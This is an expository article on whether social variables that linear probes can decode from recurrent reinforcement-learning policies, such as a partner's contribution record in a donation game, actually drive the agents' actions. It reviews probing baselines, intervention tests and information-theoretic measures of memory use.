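# Decodable versus causally used social variables in reinforcement learning policies

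## Recurrent policies, social dilemmas and the difference between storing and using

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a computer program, called an agent. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number after each one, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to higher totals more likely. When other agents share the environment, the reward often also depends on their skill, goals and past behaviour. A fact of this kind about another agent or its behaviour is a social variable. Researchers can often predict social variables from a trained agent's internal activations, even when the agent was not explicitly trained to represent them. Testing whether the agent's actions depend on this stored information requires a different kind of experiment.

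### Policies with memory

A policy is the rule that produces an agent's next action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training by reward means adjusting the network's weights to raise the total it collects over an episode, which is one complete run of the game or task. A network that receives only the current observation cannot respond to anything that happened earlier. A recurrent network can, because it carries a vector of activations, the hidden state h, from one step to the next. At step t it combines the previous hidden state with the new observation o_t:

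h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

It then turns the result into a probability for each available action a:

π(a | h_t)

The agent draws its action from these probabilities. After training, the weights of f and π stay fixed, while h changes with every observation. Any information the agent gathers about an unfamiliar partner during an episode can therefore affect its next action only through h_t.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies an agent that makes soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The agent's hidden state is a list of 128 numbers. Each episode pairs it with a partner that has its own speeds at preparing ingredients and serving. The agent never observes those speeds directly, and it is rewarded only for the cooking. If the hidden state comes to encode the partner's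 speeds, that is a by-product of learning to make soup.

### A repeated game with a cost and a benefit

Cooking is a shared goal, but reciprocity becomes interesting where interests partly conflict, as in a social dilemma. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each individual has a reason not to cooperate. Game theorists describe the two-player case with four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when neither does. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the other player gets T. The conditions in *Fairness over Equality* (2026) require that each player prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection (R > P) and to cooperating alone (R > S), but still has a reason to defect because of greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. In a prisoner's dilemma, both are present.

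Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning, using games in which cooperating takes many moves. They treated cooperativeness as a property of policies rather than single actions. Reciprocity is also a property of policies. A single contribution reveals almost nothing about whether an agent repays its partners, because reciprocity depends on how the agent's probability of contributing varies with what the partner did before.

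A very small game is enough to show the problem. Two players meet for many rounds, and in each round each player chooses whether to contribute. Contributing costs the player 1 and gives the partner 3, so R = 2, P = 0, T = 3 and S = −1, which satisfies all the conditions above. This is an example of the donation game, in which a player pays a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*).

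After each round, the agent observes only the partner's last action and its own last payoff. Let z be the share of the last four rounds in which the partner contributed. This contribution record can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A player needs only this record to follow what Glynatsi and her co-authors call a counting strategy, which responds to how often the other player cooperated in the last n rounds and ignores the order. No single observation contains z, so an agent that responds to it must hold it in memory. One simple way, which a trained network need not use, is to reserve four entries of the hidden state for the partner's last four actions, with 1 for a contribution and 0 otherwise. Each round, the newest action replaces the oldest, and z is the average of the four entries.

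Each partner follows a script set by coin flips before the episode begins, so nothing the agent does can change the partner's moves. This removes a confound from the experiments, because the partner's record cannot be a response to the agent's own behaviour. It also strongly affects how useful the record is to the agent.

### Three agents with the same record in memory

Three invented agents play this game. Each computes L, the log-odds of contributing, and contributes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)). An L of 0 means an even chance, and a positive L means the agent contributes more often than not.

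Agent A has log-odds of 1.5 whatever the partner has done. Its hidden state contains the partner's last four actions, but they have zero weight in its output.

Agent B has log-odds of −2 + 4z. Since 4z is the number of contributions in the last four rounds, each of those contributions adds 1 to the log-odds.

Agent C has log-odds of −2 + 4m, where m is the share of the last four rounds in which the partner's 3 units arrived. It can compute m from its payoffs alone, because its payoff is 2 or 3 when the units arrive and 0 or −1 when they do not.

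| Agent | Log-odds | z = 0 | z = 0.25 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.75 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | −2 + 4z | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| C | −2 + 4m | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The table gives each agent's probability of contributing in ordinary play, where every contribution delivers its 3 units and m therefore equals z in every round. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict a variable from the hidden state of a frozen network, will decode z perfectly from all three agents. In Agent C the probe is actually decoding m, but ordinary play cannot reveal the difference. Agents B and C also behave identically, so an observer with a full log of their actions and a perfect probe still could not tell them apart.

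### Decodable, used, useful, reciprocal

Four questions about z are often confused. The first is whether z is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it from the hidden state better than proper baselines do. By this standard, z is decodable from agents A, B and C. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control policies, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A variable is weakly decodable if the probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate after someone changes the inputs on which the variable depends. Agent C would fail the stronger test, because if a partner contributed but the 3 units were lost, the probe would predict that the partner had given nothing.

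A variable is used if changing its stored value changes the agent's action probabilities, now or later. The definition describes an intervention. Take a hidden state h, rewrite the part that stores z, leave everything else alone and let the network carry on. The immediate effect of going from an empty record to a full one is

π(contribute | h with z set to 1) − π(contribute | h with z set to 0).

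This difference is 0 for Agent A and 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for Agent B. It is also 0.76 for Agent C, because editing what the probe takes to be z changes m. A correlation between z and the agent's actions cannot replace this measure, because the two can rise together without z having any influence. This would happen if partners contributed more towards the end of an episode and the agent did too, but only because it was counting rounds. The words "or later" are needed because an edit can leave the current action unchanged and still change what f writes into memory for a later round.

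In the philosophical literature, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Use and usability*, between internal states that carry information, states whose information serves the system's goals, states in a format that later processing could read, and states that play a causal role. They point out that a state can have the first three properties and still go unused. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. For example, if Agent B's stored record is falsely set to 1 while it faces a partner who has given nothing, it contributes to this free-rider 88 per cent of the time, whereas the same false record has no effect in Agent A.

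Experiments confirm that real networks can ignore variables that probes decode well and use variables that probes decode poorly. In an early test on language models, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property such as part of speech from a network's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the network relied on the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, similar swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a probe's failure does not prove that a variable is unused.

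*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) is the closest match to the running example because it studies recurrent policies trained by reward. Allchin's agents steer a small machine through a few hidden states by choosing some of the symbols that move it, and they earn a reward only if it finishes in the right state. On one task, the machine's state was decodable but the agents played well below the best possible level. Allchin edited the hidden state of five separately trained agents along the decoded direction and checked whether the preferred action changed as the edit implied. It did in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Three agents were more sensitive to the decoded edit than to random edits, and two were not. The decoded variable describes a task rather than a partner, but the result casts doubt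 on inferring use from a probe, since the five agents shared an architecture, a training method and a task.

A variable is useful if acting on it raises the agent's return, which depends on the environment as much as on the agent. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze, which has no use for the texture of the walls until it wants a good place to climb out. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the exact condition for the donation game. Let r be the partner's reciprocity, meaning how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If cooperating has cost c and gives the other player benefit b, one extra unit of cooperation brings the agent back b times r, so cooperating raises its return only when r exceeds c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold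 is one third.

A scripted partner has r = 0, so contributing never increases an agent's reward and remembering z doesn't help. Suppose scripted partners contribute half the time. An agent that never contributes then earns an average of 1.5 per round, while agent A earns 0.68. Agent B contributes in half of all rounds and earns 1.0, the same as it would earn if it ignored its partner and decided by coin flip. So B uses a variable that doesn't help it. Reward training against scripted partners would push any of the three agents towards never contributing, so an agent like B would have to come from training with more responsive partners or from training that stopped early.

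*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the opponent's type correctly only 26 per cent of the time, yet it gave the best move a probability of 0.87, because constant defection is the best reply to random play whether or not the model recognises it. Recognition mattered more against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, where cooperating was the best reply. Remembering history is also useful in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), where agents train against a mixture of other learners and randomly drawn strategies. The agents aren't told which type they are facing, so they have only the record of play from which to work out a good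 reply.

An agent can also make mistakes that a variable decodable from its activations would have prevented. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on navigating a small grid. At 34 to 58 per cent of decision points, depending on the model, a probe correctly identified the best move from the activations while the model chose a worse one. These errors do not prove that the models ignored the information entirely, since other factors may have outweighed it.

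The last question is whether an agent's use of z amounts to reciprocity. Agent A does not reciprocate, because it treats everyone alike, even though it contributes more often than B does to most partners. On Wolfe and Plotkin's measure, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors both score zero. Agent B responds to what its partner did, but it would not meet every theorist's standard. Glynatsi and her co-authors work out which counting strategies can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. In this game, such a strategy must contribute with certainty after four contributions, and its maximum probability of contributing must fall by at least one twelfth for each contribution missing from the record. Agent B meets the second condition by a wide margin but fails the first, because it withholds 12 per cent of the time from a partner with a perfect record.

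Agent C contributes more after rounds in which it received 3 units, whoever sent them. If a partner contributed but the units were lost on the way, C would not contribute more in response. It would contribute more if the units came from another source, even if the partner had done nothing. Most people would hesitate to call that reciprocity. Yet C's stored value is decodable and used, and C scores the same as B on the behavioural measures because every contribution arrives in ordinary play. Separating the two agents requires changing the environment so that what the partner did no longer matches what the agent received.

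These distinctions matter when researchers study social or moral concepts in a network's internals. A probe can find a partner's generosity in Agent A even though A does not reward generosity. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a comparable gap for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations down into thousands of component features and ranked them in two ways, by how heavily a truthfulness probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the top 100 for the answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent and mostly changed the probe's output.

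## What linear probes find about partners

### Fitting and testing a probe

To find out whether Agent A stores its partner's contribution record, a researcher lets the trained agent play a few thousand episodes with a variety of partners and saves the hidden state h_t in every round. The log of the game supplies a label for each saved state, which is the true value of z in that round. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the state:

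ẑ_t = w · h_t + b

The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared error on part of the data. If the variable is a category, such as which of three places a partner is heading for, the probe computes one score per category and converts the scores into probabilities. In Agent A, the best probe puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the four entries that store the partner's actions and 0 on all other entries.

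The researcher tests the probe on the remaining data, and should assign each episode entirely to either the training set or the test set. Successive hidden states in an episode are very similar, so if single rounds are split at random, a probe can score well just because it was trained on the neighbours of each test state. A stricter test also holds out partners. If every partner in the training data is either generous or stingy throughout, a probe could score well by detecting the partner's type without decoding the record. Testing on a new partner who gives for ten rounds and then stops would distinguish the two, because z falls to zero within four rounds while the partner's overall history still looks generous.

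Researchers usually keep the probe linear because a more flexible model might compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends the simplest probe that works. Many policies also compute their action scores from the hidden state with a linear layer, so they could easily read any information that a linear probe can.

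For categories, the usual measure is accuracy, which means little without the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer. If a partner contributes on the flip of a fair coin, z equals 0.5 in 37.5 per cent of rounds, so a probe with 40 per cent accuracy has found almost nothing. For numerical variables the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of z. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. On held-out data the value can be negative, which means that the probe does worse than the average. *SkyNet* (2026) gives an example from a card game. Probes for the total of the opponent's hidden cards had no positive R² on the baseline agent. The best score, 0.168, came from an agent with extra training objectives that encouraged it to represent hidden information.

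### Baselines

The table shows how well the best linear model predicts z from different inputs, late in a long episode with Agent A. In the middle column, every partner flips a fair coin each round. In the right-hand column, half the partners contribute 90 per cent of the time and the other half contribute 10 per cent of the time.

| Input to the linear model | R², fair coins | R², generous and stingy partners |
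|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0 | 0 |
| Latest observation | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| One untrained recurrent unit | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Agent A's hidden state | 1 | 1 |

Random vectors contain no information about the partner, so a probe trained on them can learn only which labels are common. If a probe trained on hidden states is more accurate, the hidden states contain some information about the partner, but this comparison is a very weak test.

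The latest observation is a better comparison because it separates memory from perception. The partner's last action is one of the four that make up z, which is why it gives an R² of 0.25. With generous and stingy partners, the same action gives 0.73 because it also strongly predicts the partner's previous three actions. A researcher who found an R² of 0.7 in this second population could not conclude that the agent remembers anything.

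An untrained network of the same shape is often the hardest baseline to beat. Recurrent networks with random weights still mix old inputs into their current state, and a probe can detect traces of those inputs. The unit in the table halves its value each round and adds 1 whenever the partner contributes. It is untrained, yet it gives an R² of 0.66 or 0.95. If a trained network does no better than an untrained one, the probe has found a by-product of the architecture rather than of training. The comparison only tests what the memory contains, so the trained policy might still act on that by-product.

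Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to check for this in research on language. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by learning them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

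*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, so the task may be too unlike real language to make a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy also drops substantially when the probe reads a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure either one separately.

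*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant for networks that process sequences, which suits recurrent policies. It pairs each intact sequence of labels with the activations from a different sequence. In three test tasks, probes trained on these mismatched labels did no better than a guess based on position in the sequence, while nearly all the probes trained on the true labels came close to perfect accuracy. In the donation game, the researcher would pair the hidden states from one episode with the z values from another. Any remaining success would have to come from patterns shared by all episodes, such as partners giving more towards the end. A second control, closer to Hewitt and Liang's original, would give each partner an arbitrary label across all of that partner's episodes. A high score on this control would show that the probe can tell partners apart and match each one to its label.

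### Teammates, landmarks and footballers

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) reported some of the first probes for social variables in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents to play a Capture the Flag video game in teams, using screen pixels and game points. They then fitted linear classifiers for 200 yes-or-no features of the game, including whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, using 4.5 million game situations and splitting the data by whole episodes. The classifiers could decode many of the features. Information about the agent's own base appeared early in training, while information about the teammate's situation appeared later than immediately useful facts about the flags. They also found a single unit that was active if and only if the teammate was holding the flag.

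Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that an agent "has knowledge" of a feature when a linear classifier can decode it accurately. By that definition, Agent A has knowledge of its partner's record, even though the record does not affect its actions.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) report a small experiment that tested directly for information about other agents' goals. They trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, with a shared reward for covering all of them without collisions. The agents could not communicate and had no recurrent memory. Each received 14 numbers describing its own motion and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents, and passed them through two hidden layers of 128 units. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For every step, they fitted a linear readout that predicted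 where each of the other agents would finish.

Matiisen and colleagues' first results were misleadingly good because each agent usually went to the same landmark. One agent finished at the same landmark in 99 per cent of the successful episodes, so a readout could predict its destination without using the activations. They therefore retrained the agents with their order shuffled in every episode, which removed these fixed habits. A linear readout from the first hidden layer then predicted the other agents' destinations with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, where chance was 33 per cent. Linear readouts from the observations and from the second hidden layer were less accurate. The hidden layers receive only the observation, so they cannot add information about a partner's goal and can only rearrange it into a form that a linear model can read.

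A readout from the agent's final output, its acceleration, predicted its partners' destinations no better than chance. This is consistent with the network discarding the information before the agent acts, but does not prove it. An agent might use its partners' goals to choose its own landmark, and its acceleration would then reflect that choice without revealing where each partner was going.

The original agents also show that a high score can mean little. Matiisen and colleagues paired a trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent with the strongest preference for one landmark completed the task 78 per cent of the time when that landmark was free, but only 5 per cent or 2 per cent of the time when one of the other two was free.

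*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) ran the comparison with raw observations on a larger scale, for agents with a recurrent memory and simulated human bodies. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, on which a constant guess scores 0.5. Probes detected whether a teammate was the player closest to the ball with an accuracy of 0.62 from the observation and 0.84 from the memory. Some other social facts were easier to read from the observation. Probes detected a fallen teammate with an accuracy of 0.87 from the observation and 0.79 from the memory, and a fallen opponent with 0.85 and 0.68. The network had made this information harder to read, but both memory scores are far above 0.5, so without the observation baseline they would have looked like evidence that the agents keep track of who has fallen. The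 scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers divided individual time steps at random, which can put moments from the same match in both the training and test sets.

### Partner speed in a simulated kitchen

A single observation can reveal a partner's position or destination but not its ability. Mon-Williams and colleagues' study of soup-making agents is the most thorough test so far of whether reward alone leads a recurrent policy to store such a trait. The agents' memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. The partner has two jobs, filling the pot and serving the soup, and each has a cooldown, the number of steps the partner must wait between actions. Each cooldown came from the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 during evaluation.

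The agent can use these numbers to make more soup, since it has an extra action that sets which job the partner does and can assign the one that partner does fastest. Mon-Williams and colleagues also had to choose the agent's own speed carefully, because an agent much quicker than the one in the main experiments learned a policy that did not depend on the partner.

They compared three training conditions. In the full condition, the agent met many different partners and could assign their jobs. In the single-partner condition, it trained with one partner whose speeds never changed. In the non-influential condition, it met the whole range of partners but could not assign their jobs. They then recorded each type of agent with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 random starts for every combination. For each step t, they averaged the hidden states from the start of the episode to t and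 trained one linear probe for the partner's speed at each job. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 starts and tested them on the other four. The score accounted for how far a wrong answer was from the true speed.

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random vectors. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions as the agents gained experience of their partners. It was highest in the full condition and clearly lowest in the non-influential one. Agents in the full condition made more soup than single-partner agents and agents without memory. They also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster.

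The single-partner agent trained with only one partner, so its reward never depended on telling a fast partner from a slow one. Surprisingly, a probe could still decode partner speed better from its hidden states than from those of the agent that had trained with every partner but could not assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as a sign of how much it matters that an agent can influence its partner. It is at least as good a sign that a probe can decode a social variable from an agent whose training gave it no reason to store that variable. A slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, so any memory that tracks the state of the kitchen will also contain information about the partner's speed.

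The design of the non-influential condition may also explain part of the gap. Since that agent could not move its partner between jobs, the experimenters switched the partner's job halfway through so that the partner would use both abilities. Until the switch, the agent had little evidence about the partner's speed at the second job, so a probe for that speed would fail regardless of what the agent had learned to remember. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so some of the difference between conditions could come from which runs they kept.

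Two other choices make the absolute level of decoding hard to interpret. The probes were compared only with a baseline of random vectors, which any network that receives input from the kitchen should beat, even an untrained one. The data were split by random start, so the same 46 partners appear in both the training and test sets. These partners differ only in their two speeds, so a probe might learn to recognise the 46 combinations without finding a general code for speed. Testing the probe on combinations held out of training would show whether it had found one.

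Averaging the hidden states is a more serious problem. When the agent acts at step t, it has h_t, not the average of its earlier states. Suppose an agent in the donation game has a hidden state that contains only the partner's latest action. It doesn't remember the partner's earlier actions, but the average of its hidden states over an episode is exactly the share of rounds in which the partner contributed. A probe on averaged states can therefore find information that the agent never had at any single step. Probes on single hidden states, with the average of the raw observations as a baseline, would show how much of the result depends on averaging.

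In one of two further experiments, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents in 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at an unpredictable time. At step 300 of each evaluation episode, they replaced a partner who was fast at one job with a partner who had the opposite profile. Soup production recovered after the change, the agents reversed the assignment of jobs, and their hidden states, mapped in two dimensions, moved to the region typical of the new kind of partner. Memory and behaviour changed together, which is stronger evidence than a static probe provides, although changing the partner also changes everything else the agent sees.

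The other experiment used "blind" agents, which could sense only their own position, direction and whatever they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents that had trained with a range of partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Recurrent agents that had trained with one partner made 5.8, and agents without memory made 1.08. The researchers conclude that these agents model their partners, but the soup counts have other explanations. A blind agent needs memory to know what is in the pot, which could account for most of the memoryless agent's failure. Training with many partners might also produce a robust routine that works fairly well with any partner.

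None of these experiments involved editing the hidden state. For future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode and checking whether it adapts faster to the same partner. That would begin to test whether the stored speeds affect the agent's behavior.

### Games with conflicting interests

The kitchen agents all share a goal. Probes of reward-trained agents in mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict, are rare. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on systems of learning agents, describes their interpretability as under-investigated, and no published study appears to have probed a recurrent policy trained by reward for a partner's past contributions. Weis and colleagues come close with agents that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma using a 128-unit GRU, but they also train the network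 to predict the next observation, action and reward from its hidden state through linear output layers. This prediction training puts information about the co-player in the hidden state, so finding it there would not show that reward alone produces it.

The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. The prompt contained the full history. Linear probes recovered the opponent's probabilities from the activations more accurately than the models could state them when asked. A linear model trained directly on the information in the prompt predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but predicting that strategy is nearly the same as counting past actions. For more complex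 variables, such as the opponent's type, the linear model stayed near chance.

The contribution record, z, is also a count of past actions, so a linear model given the last four rounds would recover it perfectly. A successful probe for z therefore shows that the policy retains information about those rounds, but not necessarily that it has inferred anything about the partner's character. This is still informative for a recurrent policy, but less so for the language models, because their input included the whole history.

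The language model in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) is close to a real Agent A, except that it always defects. The experimenters gave Llama-3-8B 100 prompts describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent had a history of either cooperating or defecting. A probe identified the history with perfect accuracy in every layer, but the model's preferred action was to defect in all 100 cases. Perfect accuracy was easy to achieve because each history repeated a single action, and any trace of that action was enough to separate the two groups. The history may still have had some influence on the model, since its probability of defecting could have varied.

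Das and Dube tracked a 14-billion-parameter model's estimate of its opponent's type after each sentence of its reasoning. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once the estimate had settled on the correct type. This could be because the model acted on its estimate, or because the same sentence in its reasoning changed both the estimate and the probability of defecting.

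### The same probe on Agents A and B

A successful probe shows that the agent's hidden state carries information about the partner's record, which the agent needs in order to reciprocate. A probe can also show when that information appears and how long it lasts, which helps an experimenter choose where to intervene. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

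A failed linear probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a linear probe on the agent's memory detected dribbling with 0.65 accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.74.

Better probing cannot distinguish Agent A from Agent B. When both face the same scripted partner, they store identical records, so the same probe fits both and passes every baseline and control by the same margin. The agents differ in π, which a probe of the hidden state does not measure.

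## Whether actions depend on history, measured from play alone

A log of play provides evidence about an agent's policy π that a probe of its hidden state cannot. A researcher can use the log to check whether the agent acts differently when its memory differs but its current observation is the same. Training a second agent without memory then shows whether memory raises the return. Neither test requires a probe or any interference with the original agent, and the two can give opposite results.

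### History-action relevance

Write O for the agent's current observation, A for its action and H for its memory, which in a recurrent policy is the hidden state. History-action relevance is the conditional mutual information

I(H; A | O) = Ent(A | O) − Ent(A | O, H)

where Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The formula therefore gives the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the observation, minus what remains after seeing the memory as well. Dividing by Ent(A | O) gives a normalised form between 0 and 1, the share of the remaining uncertainty that memory removes.

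Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, used an early version of this measure that needs no access to the network, because H is the log of past observations, actions and rewards. They proved that it gives a lower bound on the memory, in bits, that any agent needs to play that way. They also applied it to agents that played 49 Atari games from the last four frames, and found that reliance on the older frames varied sharply between games. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, gave the measure its present name and normalised form.

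In the donation game, suppose z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent sees a blank screen instead of its usual observation just before it chooses. Agent B contributes half the time overall, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its action when z is unknown. Knowing z puts the probability of contributing at either 0.12 or 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty either way. Agent B's history-action relevance is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Agent C has the same score because m equals z. Agent A contributes 82 per cent of the time whatever its memory contains, so it scores 0. The measure separates A from B, which the probe could not do.

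The blank screen matters. The table shows what happens to the score late in an episode when the agent sees its usual observation.

| Situation | Agent A | Agents B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen, z is 0 or 1 | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Usual observation, partner flips a fair coin each round | 0 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Usual observation, partner always or never contributes | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the partner always or never contributes, its last action reveals the whole record. Agent B still computes its choice from all four stored actions, but they add no information to the observation. When the partner flips a coin, the observation shows one of the four actions directly and provides partial information about the others, because the agent's payoff reveals its own last move, which depended on them. Agent B follows the same rule in all three rows, so a low score does not mean that memory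 has little influence on an agent. A score of 0 does not rule out reciprocity either, because an agent that plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move, needs only the current observation.

A positive score is more informative. The hidden state is the only route from earlier rounds to a recurrent agent's action, so if the true value is above 0, something in memory affects what the agent does. The score does not identify what, because an agent that only counts rounds would also score above 0. Replacing H with z in the formula narrows the question, but z can still predict the round-counting agent's actions when both z and the actions change over the episode. B and C would also still have identical scores.

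### Whether memory raises the return

Tessera and colleagues measure the benefit of memory by training recurrent and memoryless agents in matched pairs and comparing their average returns, J:

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(memoryless)

They then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size, to check whether the recurrent agents are reliably better.

Agent B uses its partner's record without benefiting from it. Against a scripted partner that flips a coin, Agent B's history-action relevance is 0.09 bits, but its Δ is −0.5 per round compared with a memoryless agent that has learned never to contribute.

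The return gap has its own confounds. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained agents to control simulated bodies from incomplete observations. In two of the tasks, recurrent agents that could see only positions outperformed memoryless agents that could see the full state. The memoryless agents had no missing information to recover, so the recurrent agents' advantage must have come from some other effect of the network type. Network width and the number of simulations run in parallel also changed the results.

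Tao and colleagues recommend comparing agents that receive different amounts of information about the state, with everything else as similar as possible. In the donation game, a researcher could train two memoryless agents and give one of them z as an extra input. If the extra input did not raise the return, z would not be useful to that kind of agent with those partners. This comparison tests z specifically, whereas the recurrent agent's advantage could come from anything it remembers.

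### Directed information

Directed information measures how well one agent's past predicts another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces the idea to Marko's 1973 theory of two-way communication and recommends it for systems with feedback, where each side keeps responding to the other. Tessera and colleagues average it over the T steps of an episode:

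(1/T) Σ I(τⁱ up to t−1; Aʲ at t | τʲ up to t−1)

Here τⁱ and τʲ are the two agents' histories of observations and actions, and Aʲ is the action of agent j. The score from i to j can differ from the score from j to i.

This version is awkward for measuring reciprocity because it holds agent B's own history fixed, and that history already includes most of its partner's moves. Only the partner's newest move can add information, and B scores about 0.04 bits against a coin-flipping partner. Tessera and colleagues also define private information flow, which holds the current observation fixed as well, and B scores exactly 0 on it. Both measures suit a team whose members know different things, but an agent usually reciprocates moves it has seen its partner make.

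Versions that hold only the second agent's past actions fixed would count those observed moves, but they can miss joint influences. In a game adapted from an example in *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015), an agent has two partners who flip coins, and it contributes only if exactly one of them contributed in the previous round. Neither partner's past alone predicts the agent's action, so both score 0, although together they determine it. These versions can also measure influence where there is none, because a common external command can make two processes predictable without either influencing the other (Dubnov, 2026, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*).

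### Results from 37 cooperative scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied these measures to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks: simple particle worlds, simulated combat, robots whose body parts have separate controllers, the Overcooked kitchen and the card game Hanabi. They trained recurrent and memoryless agents with two standard algorithms. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns to estimate future reward from its own information. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the estimate can use information from the whole team during training. They ran each configuration with 10 random seeds, but did not run MAPPO on the first version of Overcooked.

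To allow for chance, they shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. History-action relevance exceeded this baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly raised the return in only 16, which were all 15 particle and combat scenarios and one of the five robot scenarios. The robot result is weak evidence that memory helped, because at their 5 per cent threshold about one false positive would be expected among the 22 scenarios outside the particle and combat groups even if memory helped in none of them.

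How strongly actions depended on history was also a poor guide to how much memory helped. History-action relevance was higher in a particle task where agents had to spread out over different landmarks than in the other two particle tasks. But memory raised the return by only 2.5 points there, compared with 14.8 in a task where a speaker guides a listener to a hidden goal. This comparison is rough because the tasks score points differently.

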